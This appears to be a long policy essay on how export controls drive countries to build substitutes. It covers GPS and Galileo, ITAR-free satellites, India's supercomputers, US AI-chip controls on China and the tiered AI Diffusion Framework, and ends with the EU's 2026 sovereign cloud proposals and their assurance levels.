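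Allied governments had not rejected the controls, however. In December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, had agreed on its own encryption limits. The US controls failed mainly because companies and programmers could get round them. They also left a lasting security flaw. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old, weaker keys made for export.

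### Satellite navigation

The Global Positioning System (GPS) belongs to the US military, but anyone can use its civil signal. A receiver finds its position by timing signals from several satellites, and a timing error of 100 nanoseconds puts its measured distance from a satellite out by 30 metres. From 1990 the Pentagon added errors to the civil signal, a practice called Selective Availability, so that civilians and enemies could locate themselves only to within about 100 metres.

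Civilians soon found a way to correct the error that the US military deliberately added to civilian GPS signals. A ground station at a precisely known location can measure the error and broadcast a correction. The US Coast Guard ran a network of these stations, so one part of the US government was removing an error that another part had added.

President Clinton ended the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals in May 2000. In September 2007 the United States announced that it would buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the ability to degrade civilian signals.

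The European Union still built a rival system, Galileo. The European Commission proposed it in February 1999, while the degradation was in force, but member governments approved it only in March 2002, almost two years after the degradation ended. Private investors dropped out in 2007, and that November, two months after the American promise about new satellites, governments agreed to pay for the whole system.

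If Europe had mainly feared a degraded signal, it should have slowed down in 2000 or cancelled in 2007. It had other reasons to continue, including contracts for its space industry and the belief, which France's President Chirac stated forcefully, that Europe would otherwise become a technological vassal of the United States. The American assurance may also have been too weak, since Washington could still deny GPS within a particular region and the Pentagon still owned the satellites. I find it hard to separate these explanations using the dates alone, but neither makes the degraded signal the decisive cause.

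Galileo, the satellite navigation system Europe built to avoid depending on the American GPS, offered its first services in December 2016, nearly 15 years after its approval. By 2020 it had cost roughly €10 billion, about three times the early estimates.

China's BeiDou took even longer. The programme began in 1994, offered regional service in 2012 and covered the world in 2020. It was already two years old in 1996, when China is said to have lost track of missiles it had fired near Taiwan and blamed American interference with GPS. That incident is often cited as the reason for BeiDou, but it can only have strengthened an existing decision. Armed forces that might one day fight the United States would want their own navigation system however accurate the civil GPS signal was. China also tried to share Europe's system. It joined Galileo in 2003 and promised €200 million, but Europe kept it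 away from the sensitive parts.

Galileo did end the United States' position as the only Western supplier. The United States then had to negotiate with the Europeans, and in 2004 they agreed to make their civil signals work together and to keep Galileo's secure signal from interfering with the American military one. The agreement left the United States with less control than before, but still with considerable influence over how the European system worked.

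### Satellite components

Until March 1999, the Commerce Department licensed most exports of American communications satellites. Congress suspected that American companies investigating failed launches had helped China improve its rockets, so it moved satellites and their parts to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's stricter rules for weapons.

ITAR applies to a controlled American part wherever it ends up, so a French company that used even one needed American permission to launch the satellite on a Chinese rocket. Alcatel, whose satellite business later became Thales Alenia Space, responded by designing "ITAR-free" satellites without such parts. China launched one in 2005, about six years after the rule changed.

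This is one of the clearest cases of a restriction causing what it was supposed to prevent. Europe already made satellites, and nobody would have removed good American parts without a legal reason. The substitution was also narrow, because Alcatel had to replace only certain components rather than create a space industry.

The effect on American business is harder to measure. The US share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from around 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% in the middle of the next decade, and the industry blamed ITAR. However, the telecommunications crash reduced demand in the same years, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. The market was also so small that a country could lose a lot of share by losing a few sales. If operators order 20 large satellites in a year, each contract is 5% of the total number. ITAR probably accounts for some of the decline,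 but we can't determine how much from the before-and-after figures.

The ITAR-free label also proved unreliable, because some of the satellites contained controlled American parts. In 2013 the American supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to pay $8 million to settle export charges, and Thales Alenia Space gave up the ITAR-free line. A buyer may not know how independent a product is until someone traces all its parts.

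### Supercomputers and fighter jets

In the 1980s India wanted a supercomputer from the American company Cray for research and weather forecasting. The US government feared India would use it for nuclear weapons and refused the model Indian scientists wanted, though it later approved a less powerful one for forecasting. India set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing in 1987, and by 1990 the centre was exhibiting a prototype of its own machine, the PARAM 8000, at a computer show in Zurich.

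The refusal seems to have been the main cause, since India founded the centre because of its trouble buying supercomputers abroad. It had a working machine in about three years. PARAM connected many ordinary processors in a clever way, but the processors came from Britain, so India no longer depended on Cray but still could not make the chips. Nor did India catch up with the leaders. Its highest-placed machine ranked 188th in the world in November 2025.

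A country that cannot replace a restricted technology may settle for what the United States will sell it, as Japan did with fighter aircraft. Congress banned exports of the F-22 in the late 1990s, even to close allies. Japan wanted the F-22 but could not buy it, so in 2011 it chose the F-35, another US stealth fighter. Japan did not join Britain and Italy to develop an advanced fighter of their own until 2022, and that aircraft is due to enter service in about 2035. The Straits Times expects a similar hierarchy for AI, in which Washington keeps the best capabilities, allies get the next best and everyone else gets a deliberately limited model.

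Japan remained a customer partly because the United States offered it an acceptable second-best product. Britain faced a harsher choice in the 1940s because the United States did not offer it a weaker bomb for most of that decade.

### Which features AI shares

| Technology | Time to a working substitute | What made copying hard | Would the excluded state have built it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
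| Atomic bomb (Britain) | Under 6 years | Plutonium production | Probably |
| Encryption | Already available | Very little | Mostly |
| Galileo (EU) | Nearly 15 years | Cost of a satellite network | Probably |
| BeiDou (China) | 18 years regionally, 26 globally | Cost of a satellite network | Almost certainly |
| ITAR-free satellites (Europe) | About 6 years | Finding replacement parts | Probably not |
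| PARAM (India) | About 3 years | Linking many processors | Probably not, or later |
| F-22 (Japan and others) | None at the time | Stealth, engines and cost | No |

Where American restrictions most clearly caused a country to build something, the projects were fairly small and reused an existing industry or foreign parts. The giant projects had other motives, strong enough to sustain them even if American policy changed. I would not treat this pattern as a general rule, because it rests on a few famous cases, and people remember successes like India's PARAM supercomputer better than the programmes that failed. But it is a reason to doubt claims that one American order caused a whole national AI programme.

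The cost of copying AI depends on how close the copy must be to the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. If that continues, a state that spends five years catching up will face costs 32 to 525 times as high as when it started. Britain had a mild version of this problem when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb a month after Britain's first atomic test. For a state that wants its own frontier model, the cost of copying AI therefore looks more like that of copying the F-22 than that of copying encryption.

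Knowledge about AI spreads much more easily than knowledge about stealth fighters, though, because companies publish open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of one of these, China's Kimi K3, on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Kimi K3 was clearly weaker on this test, but a state can download it without building its own model.

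A 1990s encryption program ran on an ordinary PC, but a large AI model needs far more hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even when each is stored in only four bits. The Straits Times puts American computing power at perhaps 15 times Europe's. So AI models can spread as encryption did, but running them still takes scarce, expensive machines, which the United States can restrict separately.

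The gap matters more for some uses than for others. UMC Utrecht could probably summarise patient records with last year's model. The Straits Times points out that in cybersecurity, an attacker can get in if their model finds one more vulnerability than the defender's. States may therefore accept a substitute in hospitals long before they accept one in defence.

Whether an assurance stops other states from building their own systems depends partly on how hard it is to break. A later president could have reversed Clinton's 2000 decision to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal. The 2007 commitment to leave the degradation feature out of new satellites was stronger, because a president could not switch on equipment that wasn't there. A promise to keep serving allies through an American company's cloud could be reversed, like the 2000 decision. The closest AI equivalent to the 2007 commitment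 would be to give an ally the model's weights to run on its own machines, but Washington would have good reason to refuse, since it could never be sure of getting them back.

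## Chip controls on China and the ranking of other countries, October 2022 to 2026

China is the best-measured case of a state losing access to AI technology, because researchers can study the American controls on AI chips through customs records, patent filings and shipment counts. Historians of the atomic bomb or GPS, by contrast, have to infer motives from a handful of dates. China is also an unusual case, because Washington treats it as an adversary and few other states could spend as much to replace what they lost.

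### How the October 2022 rules work

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced two rules. They aimed to limit China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips, build supercomputers and make its own advanced chips, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022). The rules therefore covered chipmaking equipment as well as chips. They also restricted how Americans could help Chinese chip plants, as Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls* (2022) notes.

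The company most affected was Nvidia, whose processors train and run most large AI models. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a rule about goods leaving the United States would not have covered them. BIS instead relied on "foreign direct product" rules. Jones Day's *U.S. Government Issues Sweeping Controls Relating to Semiconductors, Advanced Computing, and China* (2022) counts three new ones. Under these rules, a foreign-made chip going to a restricted customer or use needs an American licence if it comes from American technology or from a factory that uses American equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some American equipment. Alcatel could escape the satellite rules by leaving out American parts, but a chipmaker would have to re-equip its factory to escape the chip rules.

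The controls still did not cover some foreign equipment, such as the lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML makes to print circuits onto silicon. Chinese firms under American restrictions bought more of these machines until the Dutch government limited exports under American pressure, as Crosignani, Han and colleagues recount in *Securing Technological Leadership?* (2024).

BIS kept revising the rules. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. A later round targeted 140 companies and covered chipmaking equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need to move data quickly. Digital Watch's *China boosts localisation after US chip curbs* calls this round the third major crackdown in three years.

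Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but they apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres is meant to stop such rentals. It applies to access above 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

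BIS now says these rentals have broken its rules since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised companies that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the rules. This matters for any promise of access, because a Malaysian company that built a data centre relying on that advice may now have to report itself for a violation.

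### China's chips in 2026

Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023. By 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41% of it, according to Chan's testimony to a US House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). In the first half of 2026 Nvidia's share was 34%. Huawei, the telecommunications company leading China's chip effort, had 28%, and four other Chinese suppliers had 19% between them. These figures come from the research firm IDC, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier.

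Other estimates differ widely. The brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to shrink to about 8% in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia’s AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the share at zero, but he was lobbying against the controls. I trust IDC's count more, although it is unclear whether it includes smuggled chips.

Washington has lost leverage on any of these figures. Huang put Nvidia's share before the controls at about 95%. In the formula from Clayton and colleagues, with their value for goods, withdrawing 95% of the supply raises the effective price by about 82%, while withdrawing 34% raises it by about 9%. The comparison is rough because the formula uses shares of spending, not of chips shipped, and because China is such a big customer that switching suppliers would change world prices.

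Chinese chips are still worse than American ones. By some measures, Huawei's Ascend 950 series is roughly comparable to the H200, which Nvidia introduced in 2023. Nvidia has since introduced two better generations, Blackwell and Rubin. Huawei compensates by connecting many chips into one system, which uses more electricity. Chan does not expect Chinese companies to match the best American chips, chip for chip, in the foreseeable future.

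Producing enough chips is the more immediate problem. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, so it prints fine circuits in several passes on older machines. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, fewer than its customers wanted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Huawei forecast that $12 billion for the whole year, while Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter. Chinese manufacturers hope to increase their output of advanced chips fivefold within about two years. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan thinks its commercial use is probably years away.

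#### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese developers also learned to get more out of the chips they had. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. DeepSeek's V4, released in April 2026, has up to 1 trillion parameters but uses only about 37 billion at a time. Other developers compress their models by storing each parameter in four bits. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) points to Hunyuan-Large, which Tencent powered with H20s, weaker chips that Nvidia sold in China because they fell within the American limits at the time.

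American companies use these methods too, and the controls did not create the incentive to save money. But Chan argues that efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity.

China may be closer to independence in running AI models than in training them, so a good Chinese model does not prove that the country can do without American chips. DeepSeek adapted V4 to Huawei's chips and runs its own service on them. But The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models, which suggest that their developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Chinese developers have also trained models on answers from American models.

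### An old ambition with new customers

China wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, emphasises that reducing dependence on foreign suppliers was official policy even before the American controls of April 2018. In 2014 Beijing set out to lead every major part of the industry by 2030 and created a state investment fund with about 139 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before Washington put the company on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American firms may supply only with a licence.

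China also expanded production of older types of chips, which US rules mostly did not restrict. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that China's capacity to make them grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025.

But after eight years of this policy, Nvidia had almost the whole market in AI chips. Chinese companies had little reason to buy worse chips from a domestic supplier, and the same was true of chipmaking equipment. A former employee of the Chinese equipment maker Naura, quoted by The Decoder, said chipmakers such as SMIC preferred American machines and hardly gave Chinese suppliers a chance until the 2023 restrictions left them no choice. Beijing has since required chipmakers to buy half their equipment at home, even where foreign machines are available.

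State funding also increased. The investment fund raised about 204 billion yuan in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, and in December 2025 Beijing was considering up to $70 billion in further incentives. Private investors followed. About one in five Chinese companies listing on the stock market in 2026 worked on a technology for which China depended on other countries, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022, according to TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*.

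The controls therefore seem to have sped up China's chipmaking effort without changing its goal. Beijing could already subsidise chipmakers, but it had struggled to find them demanding customers until the controls created some.

### What happened to firms under earlier controls

Market shares cannot show what China would have done without the controls, so economists have tried to find out by comparing firms that lost access to American goods with similar firms that kept it.

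Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied a 2007 American rule on civilian goods with military uses. The draft covered 77 categories of product, and BIS dropped 18 of them before the rule took effect. The authors compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the 59 controlled products with firms that had imported only products from the other 18. Their basic equation is

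y = β(T × A) + firm effects + county-by-year effects + controls

where y is an outcome such as research spending, T is 1 for firms that had imported controlled products, and A is 1 from 2007 onwards. The coefficient β is the extra change in the firms that the rule affected.

Those firms' imports of the controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5% relative to the earlier average. Their imports of the same goods from all countries fell by 55.4%, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. Their research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese companies that supplied them with controlled products more than quadrupled their patent applications related to those products.

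This is good evidence that a restriction can stimulate research in the country it targets. The response came mainly from firms the state did not own, which suggests they were not simply following Beijing's orders. The comparison is imperfect because BIS chose which products to drop partly by whether China could get them elsewhere. Firms can also patent an idea long before they can make a working chip. Most of the goods in the 2007 rule were probably easier to replace than the machines SMIC cannot buy.

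Crosignani and colleagues looked mainly at the American side. They matched 92 Chinese organisations on American control lists with 358 American suppliers, and compared the affected suppliers with similar exporters for three years before and after a customer's listing. The affected suppliers ended relationships with unlisted Chinese customers 50–75% more often and formed 60–68% fewer new relationships in China. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value, and they did not find replacement customers elsewhere. The listed Chinese firms found new Chinese suppliers and bought more from other countries.

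A Chinese company that was on no list could still lose an American supplier because the supplier feared a future rule, or feared that its goods would end up with someone who was listed. This matters for the backlash argument because restrictions can give many more companies a reason to look for alternatives than the government meant to target.

Other evidence gives less support to the view that controls backfire. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) reports that American patent applications in China fell by 12–40% in restricted fields compared with unrestricted ones. It also finds that Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad, perhaps because losing the American market made innovation less profitable for them. On harm to American industry, CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes a study that found no effect of the recent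 chip controls on innovation.

None of this work measures how good China's AI chips would be today without the 2022 controls. Chan judges that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the medium and long term. This fits the evidence fairly well, since Chinese AI companies have less computing power than they would like and Chinese chipmakers have more orders than they can fill.

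### The AI Diffusion Framework

The controls on China led Washington to rank other countries too, because a chip sold to a third country could end up in China or be used by a Chinese customer. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) describes it as a three-tiered system of access to advanced AI hardware.

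| Tier | Members | Advanced chips | Most advanced closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, alongside the United States | No licence needed | No licence needed for companies based there |
| Middle | Most of the world | Licences available up to a national cap | Licence needed, unless an American or close-ally company deploys the model |
| Arms-embargoed | China, Russia, Iran and others | Refusal presumed | No exception |

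The eighteen were Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards, though small orders did not count towards the cap. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with US rules.

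Large cloud companies from the United States and close allies could apply for a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. According to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a company had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the United States and close-ally countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. An American company also had to keep at least half at home. If it had 100,000 chips, it could place up to 25,000 in middle-tier countries, including no more than 7,000 in Poland. Under these rules, Microsoft would have had much more room to expand in the Netherlands, where it serves UMC Utrecht, than in Poland.

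#### The control on model weights

The framework also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The control would therefore have loosened whenever any developer, including a Chinese one, released an open model more powerful than the previous best.

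The rule also covered the weights of closed models above a certain size that were trained abroad on Nvidia chips, even if no American had worked on them. A French company with such a model would have been exempt from the licence requirement because France was a close ally, but a Polish company would not. Poland would therefore have had less control over a model trained at home than the phrase "sovereign AI" suggests.

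#### The objections of allies

Ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. The other 17, including Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops, were in the middle tier, as were Israel, Singapore, India and Switzerland. On the day of the announcement, Virkkunen and the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected to the limits on some member states. They argued that Europe should be able to buy American AI chips without restriction, and that it was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

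Companies were meant to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. The announcement came amid protests from industry and from American partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

BIS did not formally rescind the framework until November 2026, so the framework's control on model weights was still formally in effect but not enforced when the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic in June.

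No country ever hit a cap under the framework, so it provides no evidence of how countries respond to one. But its official list showed middle-tier governments that Washington trusted them less than their neighbours. Chatham House argues in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) that repeated changes in American policy have made it hard for partners to plan, and that the growth of sovereign AI projects reflects this unpredictability. This is plausible, but Chatham House does not try to separate the framework's effect from the many other reasons a country might build a data centre.

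#### A shorter list in November 2026

The November 2026 rule brought back the ranking of countries on a smaller scale. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that the chips will reach prohibited users. US-headquartered companies are exempt if their suppliers file monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. This is a direct obstacle for governments that want AI computing under domestic ownership.

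The first reactions were cooperative. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials check how companies there use their chips, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's recorded chip revenue but used only about 1% of the chips. A government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub", as Ang (2026) reported in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*. Malaysia's trade minister said data centres should comply. Both governments seemed to be trying to keep their supplier's favour, but these statements came within days of the rule and are weak evidence of what either country will build.

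### Selling chips to China again

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling even the H20 to China without a licence. It reversed the decision that summer, and Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a much better chip, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of refusal with case-by-case review.

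The Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the new policy's conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number that went to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and Washington charged a 25% tariff on them. Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits.

Supporters of the sales argued that refusing to sell had strengthened Huawei. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the controls had given Huawei a $50 billion market. *China rejecting Nvidia's H200 chips, pushing for self-reliance* (Eastland, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then at the White House, said selling "lagging" chips was meant to take market share from Huawei. Critics make the same argument about restrictions on allies, but here American officials applied it to their main rival. Nvidia had a financial interest in the argument,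 but that doesn't make it wrong.

Supporters of the controls argued that China would keep supporting Huawei whatever the US sold. Sacks partly conceded this within days of Trump's announcement, when he said that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted "semiconductor independence". Supporters also argued that Chinese demand for AI chips exceeds supply, so imported H200s may add to China's computing power without reducing Huawei's sales. They added that the H200 was not really obsolete, since its generation of chips powered 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025, according to Institute for Progress figures cited in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025).

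Smuggling weakens the case for the controls but does not defeat it. A defender quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that they still make AI development much more expensive for China. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, lent this view some support in November 2026 when he said that the new rule on rented chips "sets everyone back in China". If Huawei could already supply everything Tencent needed, losing access to American chips abroad should not have mattered much.

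Much of the restriction then came from Beijing, which required Chinese companies to seek approval before importing even the chips that Washington allowed, and about 600,000 H200s ended up waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia still sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending in October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

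There is little sign that the US decision to allow H200 sales slowed China's effort to build its own chips. It should have done so if China was building them only because it could not buy American ones, so this favours the view that Beijing wanted independence anyway. But the offer gave China little assurance of supply. Washington had blocked the H20 and allowed it again within a few months, and the H200 was available under the new policy for only about ten months before Nvidia stopped shipping it.

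## The push for sovereign AI before any model was cut off, May 2025 to early June 2026

European governments already feared an American cutoff a year before the June 2026 order, though they mainly had in mind email, office software and cloud computing. Rudolph traces much of the alarm to Washington's temporary pause in sharing intelligence with Ukraine, which led Europeans to ask what else it could withhold. President Trump had also repeatedly said he wanted to annex Greenland. On 30 April 2025 Microsoft published five "European digital commitments" to reassure customers, shortly before news broke of the incident that became Europe's standard example of a cutoff.

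### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 Trump issued an order that led to sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. According to JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions*, the Associated Press reported in May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

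Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disputed the story, saying the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Both versions could be true, because Smith was talking about the court as a customer and the Associated Press about one man's user account. Neither version established who had decided to disconnect him.

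Hugh Milward, a Microsoft executive, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the court had made the decision, "not Microsoft". The company later apologised and asked the committee to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises a report in The Register. Microsoft still maintained that it had never suspended services to the court. If Microsoft did warn the court to cut Khan off or lose everything, as Chavez says reports indicated, it makes little difference who closed the account.

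The same committee questioned Milward about British dependence in February 2026. The Business and Trade Committee's transcript, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), records one MP asking whether Britain should worry that Microsoft was so deeply embedded in its government. Milward replied that the company's British infrastructure was "not on wheels". His answer addressed the removal of servers, which had not been Khan's problem.

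Most earlier cases were also small. Christakis (2025), in *When Governments Pull the Plug*, describes ordered suspensions of core digital services as rare and narrowly targeted, but they could still do a lot of damage. Amsterdam Trade Bank went bankrupt in 2022 although it was solvent. American and British sanctions on its Russian parent had led other banks to block its accounts, and many of its digital suppliers said they could no longer serve it.

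European law also caused a cutoff in July 2025, when the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil company partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and office software within days, then restored them just before a hearing in the Delhi High Court. Christakis finds no public evidence that Brussels ordered the suspension. EU sanctions forbid giving a listed company "economic resources", which can include services, so Microsoft probably suspended the service first and checked the law afterwards. A government can evidently cause a cutoff without asking for one, which makes the risk harder for customers to predict.

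### What a sovereign cloud changes

American cloud companies announced new "sovereign" products for Europe in the spring and summer of 2025. Google updated its range on 21 May, Amazon set out plans for a separate European cloud on 3 June, and Microsoft announced its own products later in June. Oracle had sold a sovereign product since 2023.

UMC Utrecht, a Dutch hospital, uses Microsoft's cloud to summarise patient records. Suppose it bought every protection on offer, and the US government then ordered Microsoft to stop serving the hospital.

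Local operators might slow the order down. EU residents run Amazon's European cloud, and Amazon plans to use only EU citizens in future. These staff live under European law and could question an instruction from Amazon's headquarters in Seattle or make it public. But their employer has an American owner, which must obey American law.

Encryption keys held by the hospital would help only against demands for data, and they would protect a record less while a model is reading it. Chavez says that "confidential computing", which shields data during processing, is narrowing this gap but does not yet close it completely.

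Microsoft has also promised to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if a government forced the company to stop service. The partners would still need data centres and engineers who understood the code. To restore Utrecht's summaries, they would also need a model's weights, which the copy might not include.

Disconnected operation, which Google offers for its cloud and Microsoft for its office software, gives the most protection, because an order to Microsoft would not immediately stop a system that never contacts the company. However, the system would get no further updates, and Christakis warns that isolated systems can be less secure because they miss the fast security fixes that connected customers receive.

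None of these products removes the legal problem. Even a contract obliging Microsoft to serve the hospital would not make it lawful for an American company to deal with someone the Treasury has sanctioned. Microsoft has promised to fight a suspension in court, but a challenge would keep the service running only if a judge blocked the order in time. Rudolph cites research for Congress that found most lawsuits against uses of the emergency powers law had failed, although a trade court had ruled against Trump's tariffs in May 2025. The products can still delay a cutoff, which is worth paying for if the customer can use the time to switch to another supplier.

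### The European package of 3 June 2026

The European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) argues that these products still leave customers exposed to foreign laws and service disruptions. The Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, as part of the European Technological Sovereignty Package.

The package also contained a second bill (the Chips Act 2.0), a strategy for open-source software and a plan for data centres' energy use. The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the Technological Sovereignty Package* says the chips bill aims to improve conditions for investment, increase demand for European chips, expand capacity across the industry and make supply more resilient. Europe leads in machines for making chips but depends on other countries for advanced chips.

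The investment target for the whole package was €422 billion. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) divides this into €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres, €100 billion for cloud, AI and very large AI computing centres, and €2 billion for open-source software. The Commission hoped to raise most of this money, including from private investors, but had not settled how to finance it.

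The cloud bill, the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, would have the EU triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. It would also give publicly backed projects to build frontier models a share of Europe's supercomputers. Its most detailed part is a set of four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy, with the criteria listed in an annex.

| Level | Foreign ownership | Staff and support | Foreign software | Who checks |
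|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed, with one exception | Some support may come from outside the EU | Few limits | The provider |
| 2 | Allowed if the provider can prevent foreign interference | In the EU | Allowed with safeguards | An independent auditor |
| 3 | Not allowed, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | EU citizens | Allowed with safeguards | An independent auditor |
| 4 | Not allowed | EU citizens | No foreign control over its development or maintenance | An independent auditor |

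At every level, the provider must be legally established in the EU and normally keep its customers' data there. The exception at level 1 covers owners from countries, such as China, that make companies report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them.

American companies may find Level 2 hard to reach, although its ownership rules look lenient. A foreign-owned provider must show that it has prevented its owner, or its owner's government, from reading customer data, disrupting the service or making it apply sanctions that European law does not recognise. A Microsoft subsidiary would probably struggle to show that it could not be made to apply such sanctions, because Microsoft has to comply with US Treasury sanctions. Chavez expects the law to threaten American companies' access to the middle levels.

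French ventures that run Microsoft's or Google's technology, such as Bleu and S3NS, may be better placed to qualify for levels 2 and 3. Those levels accept foreign software if the provider blocks features that could disrupt it remotely, has the security-relevant code audited, and keeps a plan for moving to other software if a foreign government restricts supply.

The Commission could also open level 3 to companies from an approved country. That country must have no power to make a provider disrupt its service, which seems to rule out the United States under its present laws. Two other conditions concern trade and would do nothing to prevent a cutoff. The country must keep its market open to European cloud companies and give them equivalent access to government contracts.

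#### Assigning a hospital's AI to a level

The European Commission has proposed a law that would require each member state to assess its public services within a year of the law taking effect, and every two years after that. These could include a public hospital that rents a cloud service to summarise patient records, much as Utrecht does.

Health is one of the sectors the bill covers, so the government would first decide whether this use of the cloud helps preserve public order. If not, the hospital would need only level 1, which an American company could probably meet. If it does, the government would choose among the higher levels based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm foreign access or an interruption could do.

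A system that reads patient records handles very sensitive data, but level 2 seems reasonable because doctors could go back to reading the records themselves during an interruption. A system that sends out ambulances might hold less detailed records but need level 3, because people could die while it was down. The Commission intends the highest level for the most critical activities, such as defence.

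If the hospital's present supplier fell short of level 2, the hospital would have up to 12 months to switch. In exceptional cases it could decide for itself to buy a service without the required recognition if it could justify the choice, for instance because no adequate alternative existed or complying would cost too much. The Commission could also overrule the government and set a different level.

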